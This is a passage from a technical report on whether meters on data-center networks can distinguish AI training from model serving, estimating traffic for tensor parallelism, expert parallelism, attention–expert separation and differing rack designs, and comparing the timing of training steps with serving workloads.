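where α is the delay for each hop and β the bandwidth between nodes, according to *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*. Adding accelerators hardly changes the time spent sending data, but the total delay grows with every hop.

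When Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a hidden dimension of 16,384, decodes for eight users on two nodes of eight H100s, each all-reduce handles 8 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or 262 KB. Sending that data at 50 GB/s takes about 10 microseconds. A ring all-reduce across the 16 GPUs also has 30 hops, which add 30 microseconds even at an optimistic one microsecond per hop. The 252 all-reduces in a step, two per layer, therefore take about 10 milliseconds. That is 40 percent of the 25 milliseconds that Meta allows per token, and at 100 tokens per second it would leave no time for computation. At the 900 GB/s of a GB200 rack, sending the data would take only half a microsecond per all-reduce, and each hop would take less time too.

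Each accelerator in this example sends 124 MB per step, or 3 GB/s at 25 steps per second, which is 6 percent of its network card's capacity. A meter between the nodes would record little traffic, even though communication takes up much of the response time. With 64 users, the volume would rise to 25 GB/s, the same as in the earlier sixteen-chip example.

Experiments confirm that adding nodes soon stops helping. The multi-node study ran Llama 3.1 70B on 4 to 32 A100s, with four in each node. Beyond 16 A100s, the time to finish a batch stayed constant or increased. On decode-heavy work, going from 8 to 16 A100s made communication take about 1.6 times as long, which offset the savings in computation.

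Pipeline parallelism sends less data than tensor parallelism, but the study found it slower for decode-heavy work. It splits the requests into smaller groups, each of which takes almost as long to process as the full set. In one test, halving the number of requests shortened a typical decode multiplication only from 0.61 to 0.57 milliseconds, while halving the matrix, as tensor parallelism does, shortened it to 0.36. An operator with slow links therefore has to accept either slower computation with pipeline parallelism or slower communication with tensor parallelism.

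Better software can make tensor parallelism across nodes more attractive. The study's all-reduce program first adds up the data within each node, then exchanges sums between pairs of nodes, so the number of rounds between nodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. The program made Llama 3.1 405B up to 1.72 times as fast in decode-heavy work.

Even within a node, all-reduces can take much of the running time. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture* reports that they took up to 49 percent of prefill time and 19 percent of decode time on eight accelerators, even though the switches did part of the adding. *SiFAR* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B ran 21 percent faster on eight accelerators in an experiment that skipped the all-reduces, although skipping them ruins the model's answers.

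*Shift Parallelism* (Hidayetoglu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) ranks tensor parallelism best for time per token but worst for total throughput. The paper's method, which the cloud company Snowflake uses in production, applies tensor parallelism within a node when few requests are running and switches to dividing the text among the accelerators when there are many. Huawei uses four-way tensor parallelism for attention in prefill and none in decode. These choices suggest that tensor parallelism across ordinary nodes is possible but unattractive, so a verifier should expect most heavy serving traffic between nodes to come from experts and KV caches.

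### What each meter would record

When a large mixture-of-experts model runs on eight-accelerator nodes, most of its all-to-all traffic crosses the scale-out network. DeepSeek-V3's decode traffic on that network is an estimated 26 to 28 GB/s per accelerator. Moving the model to a 72-accelerator rack increases the all-to-all traffic, but a meter on the scale-out network would no longer detect it.

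LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 9,087 output tokens per second per accelerator, with expert weights stored at one byte each. At up to 10 MB of expert traffic per token, each accelerator would send up to about 90 GB/s. If all 72 accelerators in a rack decoded at this speed, they would exchange up to 6.5 TB/s over NVLink to produce about 1.4 MB/s of text. At 90 GB/s, each accelerator's traffic would exceed the capacity of a 50 GB/s network card, so the service could not run at this speed across ordinary nodes without sending less data per token.

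The KV cache can stay inside the rack too. In *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026), prefill and decode copies exchange it over NVLink, and the transfer takes about 1 percent as long as the computation. If both copies are in one rack, a scale-out meter at the rack's edge records only text and routine management traffic.

That meter would show much more traffic during training, because a run on more than one rack must share gradients between racks. At DeepSeek-V3's estimated rate of 1 GB/s per accelerator, a rack would send 72 GB/s, about 50,000 times the text traffic of the decode rack. Training therefore still sends far more traffic between racks than serving does, provided that each replica fits inside one rack and prefill runs in the same rack. Replicas larger than a rack would break that condition, as would Moonshot's remote prefill.

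In CloudMatrix384, the UB network carries expert traffic between racks, so a meter between racks would record this traffic but a meter on the scale-out network would miss all of it. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 output tokens per second per accelerator in decode. With DeepSeek's number formats, this would mean roughly 20 GB/s of expert traffic per accelerator. A rack holds 32 accelerators, so a model copy that uses 160 for decode fills five racks and sends about four-fifths of its expert traffic to other racks. Each rack would then send about 500 GB/s over UB cables, almost four times Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the gradients leaving a training pod of 128 chips.

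That meter might still record KV cache transfers. CloudMatrix384 has a separate scale-out network that connects its accelerators to other systems. Zuo and colleagues list moving caches from prefill to decode among its uses. xDeepServe can send caches over UB instead, but it uses the scale-out or general data center network when prefill runs on older Ascend accelerators outside the system. The same service could therefore produce heavy or light scale-out traffic depending on where the operator runs prefill.

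A verifier would have to specify which cables to meter and inspect the scale-up cables as well. A meter on the scale-out network would miss the gradients of a training run that fits within CloudMatrix384's 384 accelerators.

### Whether replicas or fast networks are growing faster

In the documented cases, scale-up networks have grown faster than model copies. In 2024, a typical scale-up network joined eight accelerators, while one copy of Llama 3.1 405B needed 16 in practice and DeepSeek-V3's decode copy used 320. Networks have since reached 72 and 384 accelerators, and most of the decode copies on them use 8 to 64. More memory per accelerator and fewer bits per weight have reduced the minimum number of accelerators per copy, even for larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B but runs on half as many accelerators.

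The short reach of electrical cables may slow the growth of these networks. According to Madhavan and colleagues, an unamplified copper cable reaches about one meter at 224 Gb/s per lane and only tens of centimeters at 448 Gb/s. They conclude that electrical scale-up networks can hold about 72 to 144 accelerators, roughly one rack. CloudMatrix384 already exceeds this range by connecting several racks. They expect that NVIDIA may later build a system with 576 accelerators and optical cables between racks, though they label its specifications as projections from a roadmap report.

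Very long prompts could make replicas span more than one rack. Madhavan and colleagues simulated a model similar to DeepSeek-R1 processing 64 prompts of 128,000 tokens on B300 accelerators. With 72 accelerators in one rack, computation took 56 seconds and communication took 20. With 288 in four racks, computation fell to 14 seconds, but communication rose to 36 because some of it had to use 100 GB/s links instead of 900 GB/s ones. Since computation and communication can overlap, four times the hardware would make the work at most about 1.6 times as fast.

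With electrical racks, operators have good reason to keep a replica inside one rack. If they spread it across several, serving would keep the links between racks busy for most of the job. In the simulation, an optical network that connected all 288 accelerators at four times the usual speed cut communication time to 2.3 seconds. For prompts of a million tokens, the simulated replicas used up to 1,152 accelerators.

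These are calculations for optical equipment that nobody has yet tested in such a system. They assume ideal bandwidth and no added delay, and they cover prefill far more thoroughly than decode. Still, they suggest that replicas and fast networks will probably grow together, because an operator gains little from a replica that extends beyond the fast network.

### Comparison with the pod of 128 chips

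Most of the documented copies fit into Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 chips. Huawei's production setup fills the pod exactly, with four prefill copies of 16 accelerators and one decode copy of 64, so all its expert traffic and KV transfers could stay inside. DeepSeek's 144-accelerator decode unit and Huawei's larger tests would not fit. For today's open models, 128 chips is therefore usually enough to serve a complete copy at a useful speed.

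However, the pod size limit does not match the hardware's boundaries. A verifier could place one 72-accelerator rack in each pod, but not two. In CloudMatrix384, the operator would have to split the UB network into three parts. The production copies could still run, but they would lose access to the pool of stored KV caches that Zuo and colleagues spread over the whole system.

The number of chips also becomes a weaker guide to model size as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could use pods of only four chips to show that it is not serving especially large models. They give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which does not fit on eight H100s at two bytes per weight. But four accelerators with 288 GB each can now hold the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

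The same applies to training inside a pod. A pod of 128 H100s would take 128 times as long as the original Llama run. The following estimates extend that calculation to newer scale-up networks, assuming that training speed is proportional to peak eight-bit arithmetic speed, which is about 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations per second) for an H100.

| Scale-up network | Accelerators | Petaflops per accelerator | Equivalent H100s | Time compared with the original Llama run |
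|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pod of H100s | 128 | 2 | 128 | 128 times |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 4.5 | 160 | 100 times |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 1.5 | 290 | 57 times |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 17.5 | 630 | 26 times |
| Projected 576-accelerator system | 576 | 35 | 10,000 | 1.6 times |

Real speeds would differ, and the last row rests on a speculative design. But even under the strictest cap on its outside connection, a single Rubin rack would slow training by much less than the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart wanted. A pod of 128 Rubin accelerators would take about 15 times as long as the original run. To restore the hundredfold slowdown, a verifier would have to limit a pod to about 18 accelerators. That is enough for most of the smaller model copies in the deployment table, but not for the decode copies of 64 or more chips that operators use for fast service.

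## MegaScale-Infer and the separation of attention from expert layers

Most of the deployments described so far run a model's attention and expert layers on the same accelerators. Attention–FFN disaggregation puts them on separate ones, so every token travels between two groups of machines at every layer. FFN stands for feed-forward network, the part of a layer that contains the experts. In April 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described such a system, called MegaScale-Infer. Huawei and NVIDIA have since designed their own versions, and in 2026 ByteDance applied the same split to training.

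### Why experts leave accelerators underused

To decode efficiently, an accelerator has to use each weight it reads from memory for many tokens. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *MegaScale-Infer* that an A100 needs at least 156 tokens to stay busy, because it performs 312 trillion operations per second and reads 2 TB of memory per second (312 ÷ 2 = 156).

A dense model reaches full speed with a batch of that size, but a mixture-of-experts model divides the batch among its experts. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, sends each token to two of eight experts. Each expert then receives an average of 39 tokens and uses a quarter of the available arithmetic. In general, for an A100,

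utilization = (experts per token ÷ number of experts) × (tokens ÷ 156),

up to a maximum of 1. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts, so it would need about 5,000 tokens.

Memory and latency limit the batch size on each machine, because every request needs space for its KV cache and large batches delay each user's next token. A larger batch also doesn't make attention more efficient, because the accelerator has to read each request's separate cache at every step.

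DeepSeek collects enough tokens for each expert by spreading one model copy over many accelerators that all run both attention and experts. Separating attention from the experts lets the operator choose the number of accelerators for each independently. For example, four attention nodes with 156 requests each could feed a single set of Mixtral experts, and each expert would receive 156 tokens.

### One micro-batch through MegaScale-Infer

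MegaScale-Infer applies this separation to decode and runs prefill on another cluster. Each attention node has one to eight accelerators and holds a copy of the attention weights and the KV caches of its own requests. Each expert node holds the weights of one expert. The system splits the batch into micro-batches.

An attention node computes attention for a micro-batch and chooses experts for each token. It then sorts the activations by destination and sends them to the expert nodes, which pool the tokens from all attention nodes, process them and return the results. The attention node adds up the results for each token and starts on the next layer. In Mixtral, a token makes 56 of these round trips.

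With one micro-batch, each side would be idle while the other worked. MegaScale-Infer therefore alternates between several, so that an attention node processes one while the experts process another. Suppose both sides need the time *T* per micro-batch and a transfer in one direction takes *C*, which must be shorter than *T*. The number of micro-batches has to be at least

2 × (1 + C/T).

Three micro-batches are enough if a transfer takes less than half as long as the computation; otherwise the system needs four. The operator adjusts the number of attention nodes so that the attention and expert computations take the same time. In tests with DBRX, a Databricks model, eight copies of the attention layers gave the best balance. Fewer copies left the expert nodes idle part of the time, and more copies left the attention nodes idle.

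Zhu and colleagues tested MegaScale-Infer on 64 Ampere-generation accelerators, each with a 25 GB/s network card. They compared it with vLLM and NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, on models of 132 to 317 billion weights. Each user had to receive a token at least every 150 milliseconds. On Mixtral and DBRX, it generated up to 2.56 times as many tokens per accelerator as vLLM and 1.28 times as many as TensorRT-LLM. On the largest model, which the other programs had to spread over two nodes, it generated 7.11 times as many as vLLM and 1.90 times as many as TensorRT-LLM. Alternating between two micro-batches instead of running one raised throughput 1.9-fold, and adding a third raised it another 10 to 38 percent.

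MegaScale-Infer also used H20s for attention because of their fast memory and L40S accelerators for the experts because of their low cost per operation. This combination produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per unit of cost as TensorRT-LLM running on H20s alone.

These tests favored separation in several ways. The models had at most 32 experts per layer, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and the other programs relied mainly on tensor parallelism rather than DeepSeek's wide expert parallelism. Zhu and colleagues also attribute part of the gain on the largest model to those programs' limitations when running on several nodes. A token every 150 milliseconds is also slow compared with the 35 milliseconds that Huawei's commercial service aims for.

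### Traffic per token

If every chosen expert receives its own copy of a token, the traffic per token in bytes is

expert layers × experts per token × hidden dimension × (bytes per number sent + bytes per number returned).

MegaScale-Infer uses two bytes in each direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models*, a study from the Chinese company Baidu, assume one byte on the way out and two on the way back, as in DeepSeek-V3. With the model dimensions they and Zhu and colleagues list, the formula gives:

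| Model | Expert layers | Experts per token | Hidden dimension | Bytes out and back | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56 | 2 | 6,144 | 2 + 2 | 2.8 MB |
| Step3 (StepFun) | 56 | 3 | 7,168 | 1 + 2 | 3.6 MB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | 8 | 7,168 | 1 + 2 | 10.0 MB |
| ERNIE-4.5 (Baidu) | 51 | 8 | 8,192 | 1 + 2 | 10.0 MB |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 60 | 8 | 7,168 | 1 + 2 | 10.3 MB |

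Separating attention from the experts hardly changes these amounts, because ordinary expert parallelism sends the same copies. Forwarding within nodes reduces the traffic here too. If DeepSeek-V3's experts fill two nodes and each node receives one copy of each token, the total is 2.5 MB.

Separating attention from expert layers does change which machines exchange data. In ordinary expert parallelism, every accelerator sends its own tokens and also processes tokens from others. After separation, data needs to travel only between the attention group and the expert group, as *Efficient MoE Inference with Fine-Grained Scheduling of Disaggregated Expert Parallelism* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes. The groups usually differ in size, so each machine in the smaller group handles more traffic. With DeepSeek's number formats, an attention machine also receives twice as many bytes as it sends.

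The attention and expert nodes have to exchange data in step at every layer. With three micro-batches and a token every 150 milliseconds, a Mixtral attention node would take part in about 2,200 transfers per second, half of them outgoing. The messages are small, and in an example from Zhu and colleagues, each attention accelerator sends about 197 KB to each expert accelerator. If every expert has one accelerator, each attention accelerator would handle 1.8 GB/s in each direction, more than the roughly 1 GB/s of gradients that an accelerator sent in DeepSeek-V3's training.

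KV cache transfers and gradient exchanges happen far less often than transfers between the attention and expert groups. But the two groups together still form one replica, so a meter that only measured traffic entering or leaving the replica would record no expert traffic.

### Huawei's version and Janus

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* describes a test of this separation with DeepSeek-R1 on all 384 accelerators of a CloudMatrix384. Huawei assigned 480 dies, or 240 accelerators, to attention and the other 288 dies to experts. The attention dies form three groups of 160, which take turns exchanging data with the experts. Coordinating directly with all 288 expert dies would take an attention die too long, so it sends its data to 160 of them, which forward it to the rest. A transfer to the experts takes 172 microseconds, and a transfer back takes 193.

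The system generated 2,400 tokens per second per accelerator, and each user received a token about every 50 milliseconds. Each token goes to nine experts in this setup, because the shared expert is also on the expert side. With DeepSeek's number formats, the traffic would be 11.2 MB per token. An attention accelerator would send about 14 GB/s and receive 29 GB/s, while an expert accelerator would send 48 GB/s and receive 24 GB/s. Forwarding among the expert dies would add to these rates.

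Separation did not raise throughput per accelerator. The same team reached 2,400 tokens per second at the same speed per user on 144 accelerators that ran both attention and expert layers. The comparison is imperfect because those accelerators had also handled prefill before the measurement began. But Huawei's typical production setup also keeps attention and experts on the same dies.

In *JANUS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) disagree with MegaScale-Infer about what limits the experts' speed. They argue that online services often have fewer than 100 requests per batch, so pooling rarely gives the experts enough tokens for arithmetic to be the limit. In their measurements, the time for an expert layer depended mainly on how many different experts an accelerator had to read from memory. Their system, Janus, therefore balances the number of active experts across accelerators rather than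 the number of tokens. They also doubt that splitting such small batches into micro-batches helps much.

Janus sends fewer, larger messages than MegaScale-Infer. The attention accelerators in a node first gather their activations over NVLink, and the node sends the full set to an expert node, which does the routing. The expert node distributes the activations to its accelerators over NVLink and adds up the results before returning them. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and eight experts per token. If one expert node holds all the experts, about 1.5 MB per token crosses between the nodes at two bytes per number. Sending a separate copy for each chosen expert would raise this to 12.3 MB. Traffic between nodes therefore depends heavily on the transfer method, even for the same model and the same division into groups.

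Janus can also add or remove accelerators one at a time on either side. Under light load it used one accelerator for attention and six for experts, and under heavier load it used four for attention and kept six for experts. MegaScale-Infer, by contrast, considers only combinations in which both sides take about the same time. In tests on up to 32 H100s, Janus generated up to 4.7 times as many tokens per accelerator as SGLang and up to 2.2 times as many as MegaScale-Infer. The comparison with MegaScale-Infer is weaker evidence, because ByteDance's program was not public and Zhang and colleagues had to write their own version. In a simulation of a 24-hour workload, Janus varied between 7 and 56 accelerators and used 39 percent fewer accelerator-hours than SGLang.

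### When separation fails to pay

Liu and colleagues at Baidu argue that separating attention from expert layers is a poor choice for models like DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary clusters, because the network can't deliver tokens fast enough to keep the experts busy.

Their argument starts from an assumed target of one token every 50 milliseconds for each user. They assume speculative decoding yields 1.7 tokens per step, so a step may take 85 milliseconds, and they subtract 15 for preparation and other overhead. The remaining 70 milliseconds have to cover 61 layers with three micro-batches each, which leaves 0.38 milliseconds per stage. Two micro-batches would not be enough, because an attention machine would finish the second before the first came back.

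In 0.38 milliseconds, a 50 GB/s network card can move about 890 copies of a DeepSeek-V3 token to an expert and back. When there are few expert nodes, forwarding over NVLink increases the number of tokens that reach each accelerator, because one copy can serve several experts in the same node. Once there are eight expert nodes, each copy serves about one expert and forwarding no longer helps. Adding more nodes leaves each accelerator with fewer experts and gives each expert more tokens. This makes the multiplications more efficient, but the accelerator still receives only about 890 tokens per stage, so it finishes sooner and then sits idle. Liu and colleagues call this the "dead zone".

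The limit follows from the size of an expert. Each visit to an expert requires 6 × hidden dimension × expert width operations, where the width is the length of the list of numbers inside the expert. It also moves 3 × hidden dimension bytes. When the network is the bottleneck, utilization therefore can't exceed

2 × bandwidth × expert width ÷ peak speed.

DeepSeek-V3's experts have a width of 2,048. An H800 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second and receives at most 160 GB/s over NVLink, so experts separated from attention can use at most 33.1 percent of the chip's computing capacity. Without forwarding, the 50 GB/s network card would lower that limit to about 10 percent. Liu and colleagues estimate that ordinary wide expert parallelism reaches about 60 percent while the experts are computing, which is above the theoretical limit for separation. They base this estimate on tests of single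 multiplications and on DeepSeek's published load, not on a comparison of two running systems.

The same reasoning explains why MegaScale-Infer did well. Mixtral's experts have a width of 16,384, eight times that of DeepSeek-V3's. With two bytes per value in each direction and 25 GB/s per accelerator, the network could supply almost twice as many tokens as an A100 can process.

Uneven load causes a further loss. When some requests are long or some experts are popular, an operator of an ordinary system can reduce the batch slightly and use the time saved on one kind of layer for the other. After separation, the two kinds of layer run on different machines, so the time saved on one can't be used for the other. Baidu's analysis also assumes that the two groups change size by whole nodes. Suppose eight attention nodes feed two expert nodes, and uneven load means the experts can handle only 80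 percent of the usual tokens. The best match would be 6.4 attention nodes, so the operator has to choose six or seven. By Baidu's method, throughput per node falls by about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent in an ordinary system. A delay on either side also quickly holds up the other. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AFORE*, also find that separation can make uneven load more harmful, and propose moving experts between machines as demand shifts.

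*AFD-Ledger* (2026) also supports the view that busier experts do not guarantee a faster service. In one case with identical accelerators on both sides, separation raised the experts' utilization from 27.9 to 84.3 percent, but the whole deployment produced only 71 percent as many tokens as the best deployment without separation, because the accelerators set aside for experts could no longer hold requests.

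According to Liu and colleagues, faster networks would change the result. In a GB200 rack, each accelerator receives 720 GB/s from any other and the ceiling for DeepSeek-V3 rises to 65.5 percent, although the accelerators are also faster. Wider experts also raise the ceiling, and StepFun gave the experts in Step3 a width of 5,120. Most developers, however, are moving toward many narrow experts because they make training more efficient. Separation may also be worthwhile if the operator can buy different hardware for the attention and expert layers.

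### Chips for separate parts of serving

NVIDIA now sells such hardware. Its Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 LPUs, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026 was in full production. In one configuration, according to NVIDIA, Rubin accelerators in a separate rack run attention and hold the KV caches while the LPUs run the feed-forward layers, and the two exchange activations for every token. NVIDIA runs the experts on chips with fast memory, rather than on chips with low-cost arithmetic as ByteDance did. This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that the experts' speed depends on memory in small batches.

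NVIDIA had earlier planned a different specialized chip, Rubin CPX, to process long prompts faster. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX everything we know* concludes that the LPX rack replaced it.

NVIDIA also offers LPX racks for ordinary prefill–decode disaggregation and for drafting tokens in speculative decoding, neither of which requires separating attention from experts. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes the prefill–decode configuration, in which the Rubin rack transfers the KV cache once per turn and the LPUs then generate the answer.

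There is less evidence that companies serve users this way every day. ByteDance tested MegaScale-Infer with requests from its own production service, but the tests don't show how widely the company uses the system. In February 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues described Huawei's combined deployment as the typical one and the separated one as a proposal within a larger effort to split up serving. *Should You Split Decode?* (November 2026) lists seven systems that use this separation, including ByteDance's, Huawei's and the Rubin–LPX combination. It also warns that a gain in one deployment does not show that separation will be the better choice for future models and hardware.

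The Rubin–LPX design puts attention in one rack and experts in another, so a meter at the edge of a rack would measure activations crossing at every layer, however small the model is. If each DeepSeek-V3 token's activations cross once per layer in each direction, and the LPUs distribute them among themselves, each token adds 1.25 MB of traffic between racks. At about 1,600 tokens per second for each of the 72 Rubin accelerators, this would equal the gradient traffic the rack would send and receive in training at DeepSeek-V3's estimated rate. LMSYS measured more than five times that speed on a GB200 rack, although an operator who uses LPUs for quick answers may accept lower throughput. A verifier would therefore have to place the meter around the Rubin rack and its LPX racks together.

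### DisagMoE brings the separation into training

*DisagMoE* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, May 2026), from a team that includes ByteDance researchers, applied the same split to training. The team wanted to reduce the delay from communication. When it trained mixture-of-experts models on 64 H800s, exchanging data with the experts took up to half of each step. Existing methods overlap this exchange with computation, but attention and experts need different amounts of computing for each byte they exchange, so some of the communication still adds to the step time.

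DisagMoE puts attention and expert layers on separate groups of accelerators. In the forward pass, attention machines send activations to the expert machines, which send their results to the attention machines for the next layer. In the backward pass, gradients of the activations travel the same route in reverse. The system alternates between micro-batches so that both groups can compute while data is in transit. Zeng and colleagues based its communication software partly on ideas from MegaScale-Infer.

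In MegaScale-Infer, the attention side holds the attention weights of every layer, and the expert side holds all the experts. This arrangement runs out of memory when training large models, because training also has to store gradients and the optimizer's data. DisagMoE therefore divides each side into several groups and gives each group only some of the layers. With two groups per side, for example, one attention group takes the even-numbered layers and the other takes the odd-numbered ones.

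The best ratio of attention accelerators to expert accelerators depends on the length of the training texts, because attention computation grows faster than expert computation as texts get longer. With 16,000-token texts, 16 attention accelerators for every 10 expert accelerators worked best. With 4,000-token texts, equal numbers were best or nearly so. Pretraining uses fixed lengths, so an operator can set the ratio in advance, while Janus has to adjust it to changing demand.

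DisagMoE trained models of up to 235 billion weights on 128 H800s up to 1.81 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training program from NVIDIA. It was only 5 to 13 percent faster on average than DeepSeek's DualPipe, so developers who already use DualPipe have much less reason to switch.

If developers do adopt this separation for training, the traffic measured between attention and expert machines will look more alike in training and serving. In both, the machines exchange activations in both directions at every layer, and the two groups of machines are often unequal in size. The backward pass doubles the traffic per token, as in ordinary training, but does not make that traffic easier to recognize.

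The clearest remaining difference between serving and training is the traffic among the attention machines. In serving, these machines need to exchange activations with each other only where several share a layer through tensor parallelism. In training, copies of the same attention layers have to average their weight gradients at every step. If the cluster holds only one copy of each expert, the experts' weights don't need this exchange, so in a model like DeepSeek-V3 it would cover only the 17 billion weights outside the experts, out of 671 billion. To detect it, a verifier would have to meter the links among the attention machines separately from the much heavier traffic to the experts.

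## When traffic rises and falls in a training run and in a serving cluster

Only training exchanges gradients at every step, so a verifier might recognize it by the timing of its traffic, even where serving sends similar amounts of data per second. A training run repeats the same step for weeks, while the load on a service depends on when people and programs send requests. But a serving cluster also works in a loop, with one pass through the model for each new token, so a verifier can tell the two apart by timing only with a fast enough meter.

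### Inside a training step

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded the traffic that one accelerator sent while training GPT-145B, a dense model with 145 billion weights. The accelerator alternated regularly between sending data and computing. Training divides each batch into micro-batches, and every micro-batch needs a forward and a backward pass. A step with *m* micro-batches therefore has 2*m* blocks of traffic, each with many tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline hand-off. The blocks took the same time throughout the run.

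This rhythm is weaker evidence of training than it seems. According to the paper's list of configurations, the 64 accelerators held a single copy of GPT-145B, so they had no other copy to exchange gradients with. The recorded pattern came from tensor and pipeline parallelism, which serving also uses.

The paper's formula for computation gives a rough length for the blocks. Each weight needs about eight operations per token: two in the forward pass, two to recalculate activations that the system did not store, and four in the backward pass. Suppose a micro-batch holds one text of 2,048 tokens and the accelerators reach 40 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. One micro-batch then takes

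8 × (145 billion ÷ 64) × 2,048 ÷ (0.4 × 989 trillion) = 94 milliseconds,

of which the forward pass takes about 23. A batch of 96 texts needs roughly ten seconds, including the time to fill and empty the pipeline. The run would thus have a fast rhythm of about 11 micro-batches per second inside a slow rhythm of one step every ten seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a similar combination in electricity use, with fluctuations of 5 to 30 per second during the high-power part of a slower training cycle.

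The slow rise and fall of traffic can be easier to recognize between nodes. *HyGra* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated pipeline-parallel training. Traffic between nodes rose as the first micro-batches entered the pipeline, stayed level while it was full, and fell to zero as the last ones left, and then the pattern repeated.

Traffic from mixture-of-experts models is less predictable because the router's choices depend on the text. But when Li and colleagues trained a small model of this kind, with 1.3 billion weights, they found that the backward pass repeated each layer's two all-to-alls, with the same amounts sent between the same accelerators. Serving lacks these repetitions, so a device that recorded how much each accelerator sent to every other could look for them as a sign of training, although the researchers did not test this. An operator could hide the repetitions by padding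 all messages to the same size.

In *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured regularity differently, as the share of time that traffic was in a steady state. They wanted to speed up simulations by skipping periods in which nothing new happens. In their simulations, the share was more than 99 percent for dense models and about 97.5 percent for mixture-of-experts models. In a recording of a real 18-billion-weight model training on 256 A100s, it was 98.8 percent.

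These percentages count a transfer as steady if its speed hardly changes while it is running, so an accelerator that sends at full speed for one second and then pauses for nine can still score close to 100 percent. Better evidence of repetition comes from the same recording, in which transfers competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns. Long and colleagues expect fewer repetitions in public clouds, where many customers share the network. They did not test a large serving cluster, which also repeats the same exchanges in every layer.

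### Bursts and busy periods in serving

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), the longest public record of serving, covers requests rather than network traffic. It analyzes 6.12 billion requests to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 190 per second. Demand was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower at night and on weekends.

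The requests to individual models came in bursts. To measure this, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by the average gap. Independent random arrivals give a value of 1, and most models on the platform had higher values. Busy and quiet periods also tended to persist.

*Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports faster changes, based on records from two commercial providers and a public site for comparing models. On average, 23 to 50 percent of the models were processing requests at any moment, and the set of active models changed 54 to 766 times per hour. That is one change every 5 to 67 seconds, about as often as a large training run completes a step, but at irregular intervals. Many models had 40 to 100 idle periods per hour.

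A burst of requests may not cause an equal burst of network traffic. A busy replica handles new requests in steps it would run anyway, and an idle replica may still run empty passes. Operators also start and stop replicas as demand changes. For one popular model, Nixon and colleagues found that the number of replicas followed the number of tokens processed per hour. On a busy day, most replicas had similar request rates and only a few went quiet around midday. A meter on one replica could therefore record a fairly constant load while demand for the whole service rose and fell.

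### Layers, steps and days

The shortest cycle in the traffic is a single layer. In the ideal decode calculation for DeepSeek-V3, one layer takes 0.24 milliseconds. *TEMPO* (2026), a paper on balancing expert load, gives an example in which the expert computation in one layer takes 60 to 105 microseconds, depending on how the system distributes the tokens. In the GPT-145B training estimate, each accelerator holds parts of ten layers and spends about 2.3 milliseconds on each in the forward pass. Layers take longer in training than in decode because they process more tokens at once. The same is true of prefill, so layer timing, like message size, distinguishes training from decode but not from prefill.

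The duration of a step differs much more. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system whose copies synchronize at every decode step, each lasting less than 100 milliseconds. Huawei's commercial service produces a token about every 35 milliseconds, or 29 per second, and the serving systems described earlier range from about 7 to 67 steps per second. By contrast, a training step took 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B and 19.9 seconds for DeepSeek-V3.

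Synchronized decode is therefore periodic as well, but its steps are usually about a hundred times shorter than training steps. Traffic that repeats ten times per second could still come from training, because the micro-batches in the GPT-145B estimate repeat at about that rate. A verifier looking for training needs to find the slower cycle of whole training steps.

Decode steps vary somewhat in duration. According to *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (2026), the busiest accelerator determines how long a step takes, and the distribution of work shifts at every step. In a group of 64 accelerators, the average load was 24 percent of the highest. But uneven load affects the duration less when batches are small. In *TEMPO*'s measurements, an expert took the same time for any number of tokens up to about 156, because reading its weights took longer than the arithmetic.

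*Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the resulting idle gaps are long and predictable enough to fit fine-tuning into. An operator could therefore train during the gaps in a real service. The training would have to follow the timing of the serving loop, so it might not produce the strong, separate rhythm a verifier would look for.

Over hours and days, the load from a training run is nearly constant, apart from interruptions. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power use of data centers, lists pauses every few minutes to save the model's state, restart or deal with faults. The load from a service for human users rises and falls each day, but an operator can even it out. If users need 90 percent of a cluster in the afternoon and 50 percent at night, work that can wait, such as processing a large collection of documents, could use the rest and keep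 the cluster busy all day.

A long queue has the same effect. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) measured the power use of accelerators running language models four times per second in *From Servers to Sites*. Power rose and fell with the number of active requests until the accelerators were saturated. Under heavy load, it stayed near its saturation level and dipped only when the queue was empty. These measurements come from single servers. No published measurement seems to show batch work removing the daily cycle in a production cluster.

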